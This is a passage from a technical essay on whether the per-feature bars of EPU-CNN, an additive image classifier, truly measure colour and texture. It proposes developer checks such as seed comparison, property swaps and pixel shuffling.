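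In practice it probably could, because its colour terms can depend on more than colour. Suppose a red object has the value 60 on the green-red map, a yellow one −10 and the grey background 0. The map also shows the object's outline, so the sub-network for this map can respond to both colour and shape. It could classify all four cases correctly by itself, with an output of 1 for red-round and yellow-long objects and −1 for the others. The bar chart would then show the whole decision as coming from "green-red".

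The bar would still be exact, but a doctor or botanist would be wrong to read it as "the colour looks right". A red banana is the same red as the apple, yet its green-red score would be −1 instead of 1.

EPU-CNN's training may even encourage this. Tanh limits each score to between −1 and 1, so a single sub-network that has learned the rule can raise the probability only to 73% if the others output zero and there is no constant. The cross-entropy falls further if the other sub-networks learn the same rule from whatever outlines and shades their own maps contain. In the extreme case, all four sub-networks classify whole objects, and their bars measure the same thing under different labels.

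EPU-CNN was about as accurate as undivided networks on many tasks. This could mean that colour and texture contribute independently to those classes, or equally that each sub-network received enough information about the object to learn the interactions by itself.

The published results give only indirect evidence. Dimas and colleagues note that colour and texture provide cues to shape. On skin images, models with a single map reached AUCs between 0.86 and 0.89, and all four maps together reached 0.93. Four independent maps of that quality should together reach about 0.99, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. The maps therefore seem to overlap considerably, although difficulties in training four networks at once could also explain part of the shortfall. When Dimas and colleagues reshaped an apple to look like a banana, they described changes in the coarse-fine and light-dark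 scores but not in the colour scores, which is mildly reassuring, though the test used only one photograph.

### Checks a developer can run

The simplest way to check whether the model assigns credit arbitrarily is to retrain it several times with different random seeds and compare the bars for the same images. If the predictions agree but the bars differ, the bars are not reliable evidence for any claim about the class. Ten-fold cross-validation already produces ten models, so this comparison requires little more than running them on a common set of images.

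Agreement between seeds is necessary but not sufficient, because every run may arrive at the same arbitrary division of credit between correlated features. Radenovic and colleagues trained each of two additive designs 100 times on the California house prices. The curves varied about five times less when the features shared basis functions than when each had its own network. Sharing basis functions makes the explanations more repeatable but does not make the correlated features easier to tell apart.

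A more direct check is to train a new network to predict one term's score from the other maps. If it predicts the green-red score almost perfectly without the green-red map, the other terms could contribute that score instead. Retraining the classifier without the green-red map then shows whether accuracy depends on it.

A developer can test whether a term matches its name by swapping one property between images. The developer makes four versions of the same object, one for each combination of two colours and two shapes, and compares one sub-network's scores for them. The table gives three invented examples of a green-red score.

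| Version | Colour only | Colour plus shape | Red-round rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, round | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Red, long | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Yellow, round | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Yellow, long | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Only the first column stays the same when the shape changes, so only that score should be called "colour". Adding the first and last rows and subtracting the middle two tests for an interaction. The result is zero for the first two columns and 3.0 for the third. BagNet's test with two distant edits uses the same reasoning, but for image locations instead of properties. *The Quadrilateral Loss* penalises interactions during training and proposes combining this with a concurvity penalty, but does not test the combination.

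Editing a red object to look yellow usually also makes it lighter, which changes the light-dark map. Editing only the a and b channels avoids this, because EPU-CNN computes its other two maps from lightness alone. Shape is harder to isolate, since any change to the outline also appears in the colour maps. Because edits leave traces, a developer should use many images and, where possible, real photographs of unusual objects.

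Another option is to remove shape from the colour maps by shuffling their pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the outlines. A trained network may give erratic results on shuffled maps, so the developer should retrain it on them, applying the same shuffle to both colour maps so that their values stay paired. The bars for these maps would then depend only on which colours are present and in what amounts. If accuracy falls, the colour networks had been using the arrangement of the colours, and the size of the fall indicates how much the classifier relied on it.
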